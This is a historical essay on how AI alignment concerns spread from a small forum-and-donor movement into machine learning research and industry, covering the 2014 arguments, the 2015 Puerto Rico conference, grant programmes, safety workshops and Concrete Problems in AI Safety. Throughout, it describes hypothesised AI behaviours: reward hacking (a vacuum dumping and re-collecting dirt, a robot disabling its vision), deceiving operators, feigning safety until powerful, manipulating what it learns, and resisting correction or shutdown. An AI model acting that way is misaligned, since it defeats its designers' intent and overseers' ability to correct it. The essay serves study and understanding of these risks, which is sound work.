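# How alignment concerns spread from a niche movement into commercial machine learning practice

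## What alignment meant before companies took it up

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI systems. In the early 2010s, the people working on alignment formed a small network of online forums, research institutes and donors. They most feared existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. By 2020, some AI companies employed safety teams that used some of the network's vocabulary and methods, and traces of both had reached security guidance and consultants' services. Companies had adopted outside causes before, including civil rights, free software and privacy, but seldom in full.

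### Objectives and rewards

Training a machine learning system means repeatedly adjusting its internal settings to raise or lower a number. The formula that produces the number is called the objective function. A spam filter, for example, might be trained to lower the share of messages it sorts wrongly.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting, and the number it is trained to maximize is a total of the rewards it receives along the way. A program learning a video game might get one point for each coin it picks up, and it learns to play in whatever way earns the most points. The total is usually calculated as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a fraction slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

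The formula used in training is a stand-in for what the designer wants. The designer of the game-playing program wants it to play well, but scores it by the coins it collects because coins are easy to count. If the program can collect more coins by playing badly, training will push it to do so.

This happens outside games too. In 2002 Bird and Layzell described a genetic algorithm, a search program that keeps the best-scoring designs and varies them. Its task was to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. It used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillations from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein retold the case in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014) and pointed out that a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution. Machine learning researchers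 later called such behaviour reward hacking.

### The argument around 2014

A circuit that passes a lab test in an unintended way does not endanger humanity, so the movement needed several further steps to argue from such cases to a risk of human extinction.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. A machine could understand human ethics well and still give it no weight. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

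The next idea, instrumental convergence, is that some subgoals help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put it forward in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. Money, energy and computing power would help a machine prove theorems or make paperclips, and so would staying switched on. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that a superintelligent system, one better than the best human minds in practically every field, would by default have incentives to take resources that people were using, to deceive its operators and to resist their attempts to change or debug it.

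In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues argued, in a section titled "Indifference, Not Malice", that an AI system could be dangerous without being hostile. They dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction and located the danger in competition for scarce resources. They also warned that an unsafe system might imitate a safe one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. To explain why goals persist, they used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. They saw this as grounds for hope because a system with good goals would protect those goals, but the same reasoning gives a system with bad goals a motive to protect its own.

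Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the clearest explanation of why a slightly wrong goal could be so bad. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a controller divides 100 units of budget between output, q, and safety spending, s, so that q + s = 100, and the objective counts only q. The best-scoring plan is q = 100 and s = 0, which leaves nothing for safety simply because the designer omitted it from the objective.

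The effect depends on the trade-off between the two quantities. If maintaining safety did not hinder the controller's objective, the controller would gain nothing by reducing safety, so Russell's "often" is accurate. But a more capable system has more ways to turn one thing into another, so it has more trade-offs to exploit.

Soares and Fallenstein held that even extensive testing, backed by intuition, could not justify trust in a system able to find strategies its programmers had never imagined. They wanted a formal understanding of the problem first, just as Claude Shannon's account of game trees had laid the foundations of computer chess before practical programs existed. Their research agenda therefore covered decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, how an agent should reason about agents smarter than itself, and similar topics that a product team in 2014 could have done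 very little with.

The argument holds up well as a demonstration that a very capable system *could* be catastrophic without malice. The claim that it would be catastrophic "by default" is weaker, because it assumes that advanced systems will persistently maximise some goal. In 2014 the support for that assumption consisted of theory and anecdotes like the oscillator. A commenter in the forum thread *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* also objected that people's values conflict, so no machine can match everyone's. Russell conceded much of that premise in his slides for a talk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which described humans as irrational, inconsistent and heterogeneous, but he still proposed the vast record of human behaviour as material for a machine to learn from.

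### The people and the money

That institute, usually called MIRI, was the oldest organisation in the network. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with the stated mission of creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It first aimed to build such an AI itself, and only later shifted its emphasis to reducing the risk from AI built by others.

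Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford followed in 2005. A year later the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, and LessWrong, the main forum of the self-described rationalists, grew out of Yudkowsky's posts there. The investor Peter Thiel and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn paid for much of the early work. Ties with effective altruism grew from about 2013. That movement tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, and its donors were receptive to arguments about small chances of enormous losses. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the case to a general audience in 2014.

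Funding for alignment research was tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review for donors, put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute at about $1 million each and found only a couple of other, newer organisations in the area. One of these, the Future of Life Institute, held a conference in Puerto Rico that year and received $10 million from Elon Musk, about five times the two budgets combined. Even a sympathetic funder could doubt the research. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 "despite strong reservations" about the institute's work, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016).

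Russell's support mattered because he came from inside the discipline. In the 2014 essay on the discussion site Edge, he raised the prospect of "species-ending problems", then argued that there was a much more immediate reason to study the subject, because domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share a good deal of the human value system. The colloquium slides went further and mentioned "strong economic incentives". A company could accept these practical arguments without having an opinion about extinction.

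### How the word came into use

Yudkowsky's original term was "Friendly AI", which *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* used in 2001 for minds whose actions would be benevolent. The term sounded homemade and gave researchers little guidance on what to do.

MIRI replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in drafts of its research agenda between 23 October and 20 November 2014. Russell's essay came out on 14 November, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the finished document on 23 December. In the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled that Russell had suggested "alignment" to the institute before anyone used it publicly. Another participant in the thread later asked Russell in person, and Russell denied having coined the name. The dates of the drafts are firmer evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation, and they fit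 Bensinger's account without proving it.

MIRI deliberately dropped "value" from Russell's phrase "value alignment". Its staff did not want readers to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem, when it was already hard to build a machine that reliably pursued *any* given goal.

*[Resolved] Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another forum discussion, traces what happened afterwards. A 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter had already used "value alignment", to almost no effect. The researcher Paul Christiano took up the shorter form in 2016, a newsletter and a dedicated forum adopted it in 2018, and Brian Christian used it as a book title in 2020. According to the post, nearly every current use descends at least partly from MIRI, including the name of OpenAI's alignment team and the word's appearance in DeepMind's papers.

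Soares and Fallenstein reserved "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. A looser sense later became common, in which an aligned system does what its designers or users intend. In that sense, an ordinary chatbot can be aligned, and so can a system whose user intends harm. "AI safety" also has a broad and a narrow sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that many researchers would accept a definition covering all harms from AI, but in practice tend to mean catastrophes from future systems and to treat work on bias or privacy as marginal.

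### How the community made knowledge

The fullest outside study is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and examine four areas of its work. A summary at Princeton CITP, the university centre where the collaboration began, lists these as web forums and career advising, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

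Together these form something close to a parallel academy. A student could meet the argument on a forum, get career advice from people who accepted it, enter a contest for essays or technical ideas, and then take a job at an AI company while still posting on the forum. Ahmed and colleagues stress that members spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, because this gave the community a continuing voice in places it did not run. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they also found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation and risked becoming a monoculture.

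Money could spread the research to people who did not share the beliefs behind it. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described computer science professors who accepted grants from cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund and regarded them as ordinary grants. Ahmed also often met people who distanced themselves from some of the ideas but liked the community.

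Ahmed and colleagues began their study in 2022, when the community had much more money than in 2014, so the prizes and large grants they describe do not reflect the early years. The study also calls for caution because it appeared in a special issue that gathered critics of the AI industry, who reviewed one another's papers. Its account of forums, careers and reputation is easy to check against public material, but its judgement that the community was insular depends more on the observer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which is less hostile, supports that judgement. It describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and perhaps gave up some of academia's strengths in doing so.

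### What machine learning researchers made of it

The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview that Splinter published in February 2015 as *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might one day be crowded and polluted, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

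Ng saw no realistic path to such a machine in the software that engineers were then shipping. Translation systems had been trained on far more parallel text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people, which suggested to Ng that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Ng thought job losses were the urgent worry, and by March 2017 was arguing that hype about evil AI helped to whitewash the displacement of workers (Stanford GSB, 2017).

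Much of this missed the movement's argument. Ng spoke of evil and sentience, whereas Yudkowsky and colleagues had spoken of indifference. Russell had written that the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions (quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*).

The two sides did engage with each other on timing. Ng thought the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years off. Russell answered such estimates with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the extraction of atomic energy less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The anecdote shows that confident experts can be badly wrong, but not that AI was near. Ng's estimate now looks too long. A much stronger objection in 2015 was that nobody knew how to work on the problem productively, and anyone who wanted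 machine learning researchers to work on it had to answer that objection.

Opinion in the field always varied. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, had made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google. But it was Ng's joke that spread, and he was still telling it at conferences two years later.

### Ways an idea enters a firm

Sociologists who study organisations use the term *translation* for restating a movement's concern in another group's terms so that the group can act on it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) did this by presenting alignment as largely a problem of specifying the right objective function. Machine learning engineers routinely choose objective functions in their work.

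*Decoupling* means adopting a policy or a vocabulary without changing the underlying work. For example, a company might announce a safety review for every new model but schedule each review for after the launch.

*Co-optation* is when an organisation absorbs a movement's language or people but drops the demands that conflict with its own interests. For example, a laboratory might hire researchers who had insisted that theory come before deployment, name a team after their field, and continue to deploy systems before the theory is ready.

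In all of these cases, a company ends up using the movement's words, so its use of them proves little. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough for groups to cooperate around without agreeing on what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination among the harms that safe systems should avoid, while a 2024 California bill on AI safety dealt mainly with mass casualties and major financial damage.

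Looking past the vocabulary in each episode from 2015 onwards means asking what carried over, who carried it, what changed in daily work, and what dropped out. Daily work includes which tests engineers run, who can delay a release, and what a client gets for a consultant's fee. The argument of 2014 is the starting point for judging what dropped out. The people who made it thought that extinction was at stake, that a capable system might resist correction, and that passing every test would not be reason enough to trust it.

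## The Puerto Rico conference and the safety workshops, 2015 to 2019

By the end of 2014, the movement had a name for its problem and the support of one eminent computer scientist, Stuart Russell, but most people who built AI systems had paid the problem little attention. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded that year with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark as its president, tried to interest them, first with a conference and then with research funding.

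### The conference in San Juan

About 80 people gathered in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015 for "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The organisers excluded the press and banned attendees from sharing each other's remarks without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), both rules were meant to encourage candid discussion. Jaan Tallinn, already one of the movement's main donors, helped to pay for the event, as did the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute he had co-founded.

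Technology companies were involved from the start. All three founders of DeepMind, Google's London AI company, sat on the scientific committee, along with senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. Google's general counsel attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who helped found OpenAI at the end of that year. Attendees from the movement included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano.

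The programme had four themes: law, economics, the prospects for human-level AI, and the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which a machine improves its own design and each improvement speeds up the next. The session on the explosion covered whether "friendly AI" was possible and whether people could contain a superintelligent machine. Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke, and Yudkowsky then sat on a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. A year earlier, few conferences would have covered both corporate AI research and Yudkowsky's "friendly AI".

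Conn (2015) reports in *2015*, the institute's review of its year, that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that by the end "essentially everyone had signed" an open letter. The institute had picked the guests, so near-unanimity among them is weak evidence about the field. The signatures that followed are better evidence. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) listed just over 70 signatories on 11 January. Later that year the field's own journal, *AI Magazine*, reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and put the number at nearly 7,000. The signatories included Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known figures in deep learning. This method of training neural networks with many layers was behind most of the recent progress in AI.

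### "Robust and beneficial"

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long and mostly celebrates AI. It describes steady progress in speech recognition and translation and expresses hope that AI could help end disease and poverty. It also recommends more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which it explains in one clause: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

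It does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" or "extinction". It warns only of "potential pitfalls".

The movement's own writing, which discussed competition for resources and deceived operators, was far blunter than the letter. Tegmark (2015) was nearly as blunt in *Let's Get Prepared!*, an essay published around the same time as the letter. He compared humanity to ants whose hill stands where someone wants to build a hydroelectric dam, and who are flooded even though the builder doesn't hate them. He added that people control tigers by being smarter than they are, so if humans were no longer the smartest species on the planet, they might also lose control of it.

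The institute had a policy of choosing gentler words. Tegmark told a reporter that its founders had avoided the name Existential Risk Institute because "we want to emphasize the positive", a remark repeated in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*.

The letter's attachment, however, was much more explicit. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) begins with short-term topics such as unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then turns to engineering and explains how a system can be mathematically proven correct and still do harm.

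Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with such a proof can still fail the designer in two ways. The first is that φ is false because the world differs from what the designer assumed. For instance, a vision system tested only in daylight may fail at night. Machine learning researchers call the usual version of this problem distributional shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use.

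The other possibility is that ψ is wrong. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will do best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Suppose the floor holds 10 grams. A robot that cleans the floor once scores 10, while one that then dumps and re-collects the dirt nine times scores 100 and leaves the floor no cleaner. The designer should have rewarded a clean floor. A proof can't reveal this mistake, because it only shows whether the robot's behaviour satisfies ψ, and nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

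An engineer could accept all of this without holding any view about superintelligence. The long-term half of the document applies the same headings to much more capable machines. Russell and colleagues give the two standard examples of instrumental convergence, staying switched on and acquiring resources. They suggest research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction, and on secure containers for systems that might misbehave. They cite Bostrom and MIRI, and quote a Stanford study programme that asked whether superintelligences might one day "threaten humanity".

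They argue that a modest investment in such work is justified if the chance of human-level AI in the foreseeable future is not negligible, and few researchers would say with great confidence that it is negligible. They compare the investment to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. The comparison supports a small research budget if the research has some prospect of helping. It would not justify asking a company to hold back a product, and they do not propose that.

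### What the signatories thought they had signed

Tegmark circulated the letter to find common ground between people who saw superintelligent AI as an existential risk and people who thought one-sided press coverage had damaged their field's reputation. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, held the second view and signed the letter.

Selman had contributed to both the letter and the attachment. In an interview for Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Selman presented the letter as a way to calm public hysteria and draw attention to near-term problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too far into an applicant's data. Selman said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and thought it a suitable subject for "a few people". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's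 founders, told the magazine that the letter was meant to show that AI researchers were responsible people. Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had written about little except superintelligence.

Musk read the letter differently. On 15 January he gave the institute $10 million. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." In a video announcing the gift, he also spoke of scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. Popular Science added an update to its article acknowledging that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

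Within a week, one contributor had used the letter to play down fears of superintelligence, and its most famous signatory had used it to justify spending $10 million in response to those fears. Etzioni later wrote an article denying that experts regarded superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. MIT Technology Review published a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Nothing in the letter's four paragraphs conflicts with Etzioni's article, so he had not reversed his position.

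### Three hundred applications

The institute invited research proposals in the first half of 2015 and received nearly 300. It chose 37 and announced them on 1 July. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, says the awards totaled about $7 million and the institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for later.

The grants went to a wide range of recipients. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received one to make AI systems explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American AI association, planned to study how a learning system could recognise situations it could not handle. A project at MIRI was explicitly about superintelligent systems. The largest known award went to a new centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* gives the amount as $1.5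 million. The centre's application, quoted in CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), described plans to study AI systems "as they come to exceed human capabilities in most domains of interest". Grace's *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) reports that AI Impacts, a small forecasting project with roots in the movement, received $49,310.

The 36 projects other than the centre received a little over $150,000 each on average, for up to three years. That would pay for a student or part of a postdoctoral researcher's time, but not for building a laboratory. Still, the grants gave professors a conventional academic reason to work on the subject.

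Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy gave the remaining $1,186,000 so that the institute could fund every proposal its review panel had ranked among the strongest. Open Philanthropy valued the competition as the first to offer grants explicitly for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and it wanted applicants to feel that applying had been worth their time. Howie Lempel, one of its programme officers, had been in San Juan and reviewed the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to the foundation who later co-wrote the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and then went on to run Anthropic.

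Open Philanthropy's account of the grant is unusually frank, even though staff at the institute reviewed it before publication. Open Philanthropy worried most that the research might turn out to be useless, which it considered a risk for the whole field. It also saw some danger that publicity would provoke counterproductive regulation. It complained that the institute was its partner in judging proposals while also asking it for money, and so had a reason to make the proposals sound good. In the first round, Open Philanthropy found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" than it had expected from the institute's figures.

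Open Philanthropy's most telling reservation was that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. The institute had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that some strong teams at leading institutions withdrew between rounds because such small sums didn't justify the long application, though it never asked them. The explanation is plausible, since a well-funded deep learning group in 2015 had little need of $100,000. Google, Facebook and DeepMind were investing in deep learning, but the grants made AI safety respectable in universities more quickly than among the people whose methods those companies were adopting.

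### Reliable machine learning "in the wild"

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences, including ICML and NIPS (now NeurIPS). Each conference hosts workshops, usually one-day meetings on a narrow topic, where researchers present newer or less finished work. The institute sent people to these conferences in 2015, and Richard Mallah, who ran its booth at ICML that July, spoke with hundreds of researchers. From 2016, safety research had its own workshop, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild".

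Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, and five others organised the first workshop, held in New York on 23 June 2016. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had performed well in the past would continue to do so on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. He gave autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants as examples of where this mattered. Steinhardt, Dietterich and Adrian Weller of Cambridge had all been at the San Juan conference, and two other organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI.

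Readers who knew the movement's literature would have recognised some of the questions in the call, while others would have seen a workshop about problems such as self-driving cars that fail in snow. One question was how an autonomous agent should act in "radically new contexts" when it was uncertain about its loss function, the formula that scores its errors. Another was how people could keep meaningful oversight of large systems and intervene when something went wrong. The call also included the goal of making AI "robust and beneficial in the long run", which added a time horizon to the letter's phrase.

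The second workshop took place in Barcelona on 9 December 2016, at a NIPS conference with almost 6,000 attendees. In his second *CfP*, Steinhardt (2016) added "value learning", meaning methods by which a system works out what people want. The topic came from the alignment literature. It was missing from the workshop's description in the conference programme, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, and from the following year's description, ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*.

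| Workshop description | Topics it lists |
|---|---|
| ICML 2016, call for papers | robustness, adaptation, monitoring |
| NIPS 2016, call for papers | robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring |
| NIPS 2016, conference programme | robustness, awareness, adaptation, monitoring |
| ICML 2017, conference programme | robustness, awareness, adaptation |

This shows little, since organisers cut abstracts for length and accepted the value learning papers anyway. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, a review of the Barcelona conference, Krakovna (2016) writes that the workshop "also covered long-term problems" and describes several of its papers.

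In one paper, Armstrong and Leike examined an agent that has to learn what its reward is while also trying to maximise it. Such an agent can gain by influencing what it learns. For example, if people might want either a spotless kitchen or a tidy one, and tidy is easier, the agent does better if it nudges them towards saying "tidy". In another paper, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell asked whether robots should have off switches and examined the drawbacks of making a robot too compliant. Both papers put the 2014 questions about manipulation and shutdown into small mathematical models that a machine learning reviewer could assess.

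A third paper was relevant to both camps. Lipton and colleagues studied programs that learn to avoid a disaster, forget about it once it no longer appears in their recent experience, and then repeat it. They added a second model that estimates how close the program is to catastrophe and penalises it for getting closer. This would be useful for a delivery robot, for example, regardless of its developers' views on extinction.

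CSER, Open Philanthropy and another Cambridge-based centre helped to sponsor the Barcelona workshop. CSER says on its website that the workshop featured 29 papers and that regular events of this kind "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". The calls for papers had presented the workshops as a response to a technical problem, but CSER also saw them as a way to change what the profession regarded as normal work.

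Krakovna, who helped run the 2019 "Safe ML" workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, wrote that one of its main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes an event attended by around 100 people, with a programme based on DeepMind's three-part scheme of specification, robustness and assurance.

A founder of the Future of Life Institute co-organised the workshop, which took place four years after the San Juan conference. Only five of the 35 accepted papers were about long-term safety or value alignment, the movement's original concern. Fourteen were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, such as a photograph with a few changed pixels that a classifier mislabels. The other 16 covered interpretability, fairness, privacy and related topics. The balance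 partly reflects what was submitted, since half of the near-term submissions were on adversarial examples.

One panel at the workshop discussed whether that mattered. Its members saw overlap, because an agent that exploits a flaw in its reward function can be described as having found an adversarial example for that function. But they also heard a warning that the solutions might be less alike than the problems, since a fix that worked for the classifiers of the time might not be general enough to help with value alignment.

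### Polite indifference

One of the five long-term papers, by David Krueger and colleagues, showed that some learning systems have an incentive to make their task easier instead of doing it better. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early, because a person who has just been woken is easy to predict.

Krueger, who started a doctorate at about the time of the first workshops, has since described how other researchers reacted to the subject. Many mocked it in the early years, but the mockery mostly stopped around 2016. When strangers at conferences asked what Krueger worked on, Krueger would say AI safety, which meant trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would reply that this was cool and that they worked on computer vision or some other standard topic. When Krueger asked whether they were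 worried, they would say not really, and that they mostly thought about their own research. Krueger felt like a member of a cult whose acquaintances were tactfully changing the subject.

Krueger also recalls that Russell's standing did not help much with this audience. Deep learning researchers associated Russell with an older style of AI that their own methods were displacing. Bengio had moved from dismissing the concern to calling it valid, but thought a few people working on it were enough for the time being.

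Krueger wrote this account from memory about ten years later, and the conversations are reconstructions. Krueger badly wanted colleagues to be alarmed, and could easily have underrated people who were interested but did not want to discuss the end of the world at a conference. Still, Krueger had hoped to find agreement and reports not finding it, and the other evidence supports that report. Selman had said in January 2015 that a few people should study superintelligence. By Krueger's account, Bengio came to agree, and the 2019 paper counts suggest that the field had acted on that view.

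Respectability therefore meant that a student could work on alignment, publish the result and be treated like anyone else with an unusual specialism, even by researchers who disagreed with the movement. This was a gain, because most academic subjects depend on that kind of tolerance. But the movement claimed that everyone building AI might be contributing to a catastrophe, and other researchers could tolerate alignment as a specialism indefinitely without asking whether its conclusions applied to their own work.

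### Common ground or an unstated purpose

A suspicious reader could see all this as disguised recruitment, because the movement feared extinction but wrote a letter about "pitfalls", and then paid for workshops about cars and surgery that its funders valued for other reasons.

Concerns about advanced AI were stated too openly for a charge of concealment to be fair. The attachment to the letter discussed loss of control at length, and Tegmark published the anthill comparison under his own name. The July press release used the word "superintelligent" when announcing MIRI's grant, and the second call for papers acknowledged the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk by its full name. The shared problems were also real. A system that fails on unfamiliar data is a nuisance in a car and would be much more dangerous running a power grid, and researchers could study that failure without first agreeing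 on how bad it might get.

The suspicious reader is right that the reason was given openly only in the attachment, the essay, the grant abstracts and the sponsors' websites. The short texts that most people read and signed, or answered with a paper, left it out. This omission was probably necessary to get Etzioni and Selman to sign beside Yudkowsky. It also meant that nobody could cite the signatures as evidence that AI researchers feared extinction, although Musk came close to doing so within days.

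The letter recommended research but contained no requests to the firms whose leaders had signed it, such as for a delay, an outside check or a limit on what they would build. In hindsight, this second omission matters more for what companies did later. In a Bloomberg article from spring 2023, *AI is moving fast enough to break things. Sound familiar?*, Brustein observes that the documents of 2015 contain no concern that self-interested technology companies might come to dominate the field. Anthony Aguirre, one of the local organisers in San Juan, remembered the mood there as collegial and told Brustein, "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another."

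In March 2023 the same institute published a letter that did state the fear of losing control, and called for laboratories to pause their most advanced work. Thousands of people signed that letter too, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave no indication that they would change what they were doing.

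## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016

In June 2016, in the same week as the first workshop on reliable machine learning, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which restated many of the movement's worries as engineering problems. The paper described five ways a machine learning system could cause an accident and illustrated all of them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

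Three of the six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, then about six months old. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and was also running the workshop, and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. Several of them already knew the movement well. According to GiveWell, Amodei and Steinhardt had joined Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy in a 2013 meeting with MIRI. The Future of Life Institute's grant programme supported Christiano's work on the paper. Karnofsky (2016) welcomed the paper in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and described four of the six as "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy.

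### Setting superintelligence aside

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The definition leaves out deliberate misuse, invasion of privacy and unfair treatment, which they list near the end as related topics that deserve support.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that public discussion of accidents had mostly dealt with extreme scenarios, and cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the example. The paper argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can lead to speculation that lacks precision. It discusses Bostrom, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI in one paragraph, under the heading "Futurist Community".

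*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in blunter terms. It described most previous discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), by Christiano and Greg Brockman, addressed the doubt that Andrew Ng had raised a year earlier. They wrote that many machine learning researchers had wondered "just how much safety research can be done today", and pointed out that developers were already adding some of the problems to OpenAI Gym, the company's collection of practice environments for learning programs. Neither post mentions superintelligence or extinction.

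### Sorting accidents by their cause

MIRI's 2014 agenda had divided much of the subject into "value specification" (giving a system the right goals) and "error tolerance" (keeping it safe if the goals are slightly wrong). Amodei and colleagues instead sorted accidents by where in the design process something goes wrong.

| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
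|---|---|---|
| The designer writes the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is quicker |
| The designer writes the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| The designer can judge good behaviour, but only at a cost that rules out doing so often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers |
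| The objective is right, but the system has too little data, poor data or too limited a model | Safe exploration | Push a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out mopping methods |
| The objective is right, but the system has too little data, poor data or too limited a model | Distributional shift | Use methods from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Machine learning engineers work with objectives, labelling budgets and data sets every day, so they could use this table to trace a fault without having read any of the movement's writing.

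### Side effects and the impact penalty

Russell's point about omitted variables also applies to a robot that is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage sockets, walls and many other things in the room. Amodei and colleagues thought it worth looking for a general solution because different tasks share similar kinds of unwanted damage, such as knocking over furniture while painting or cleaning.

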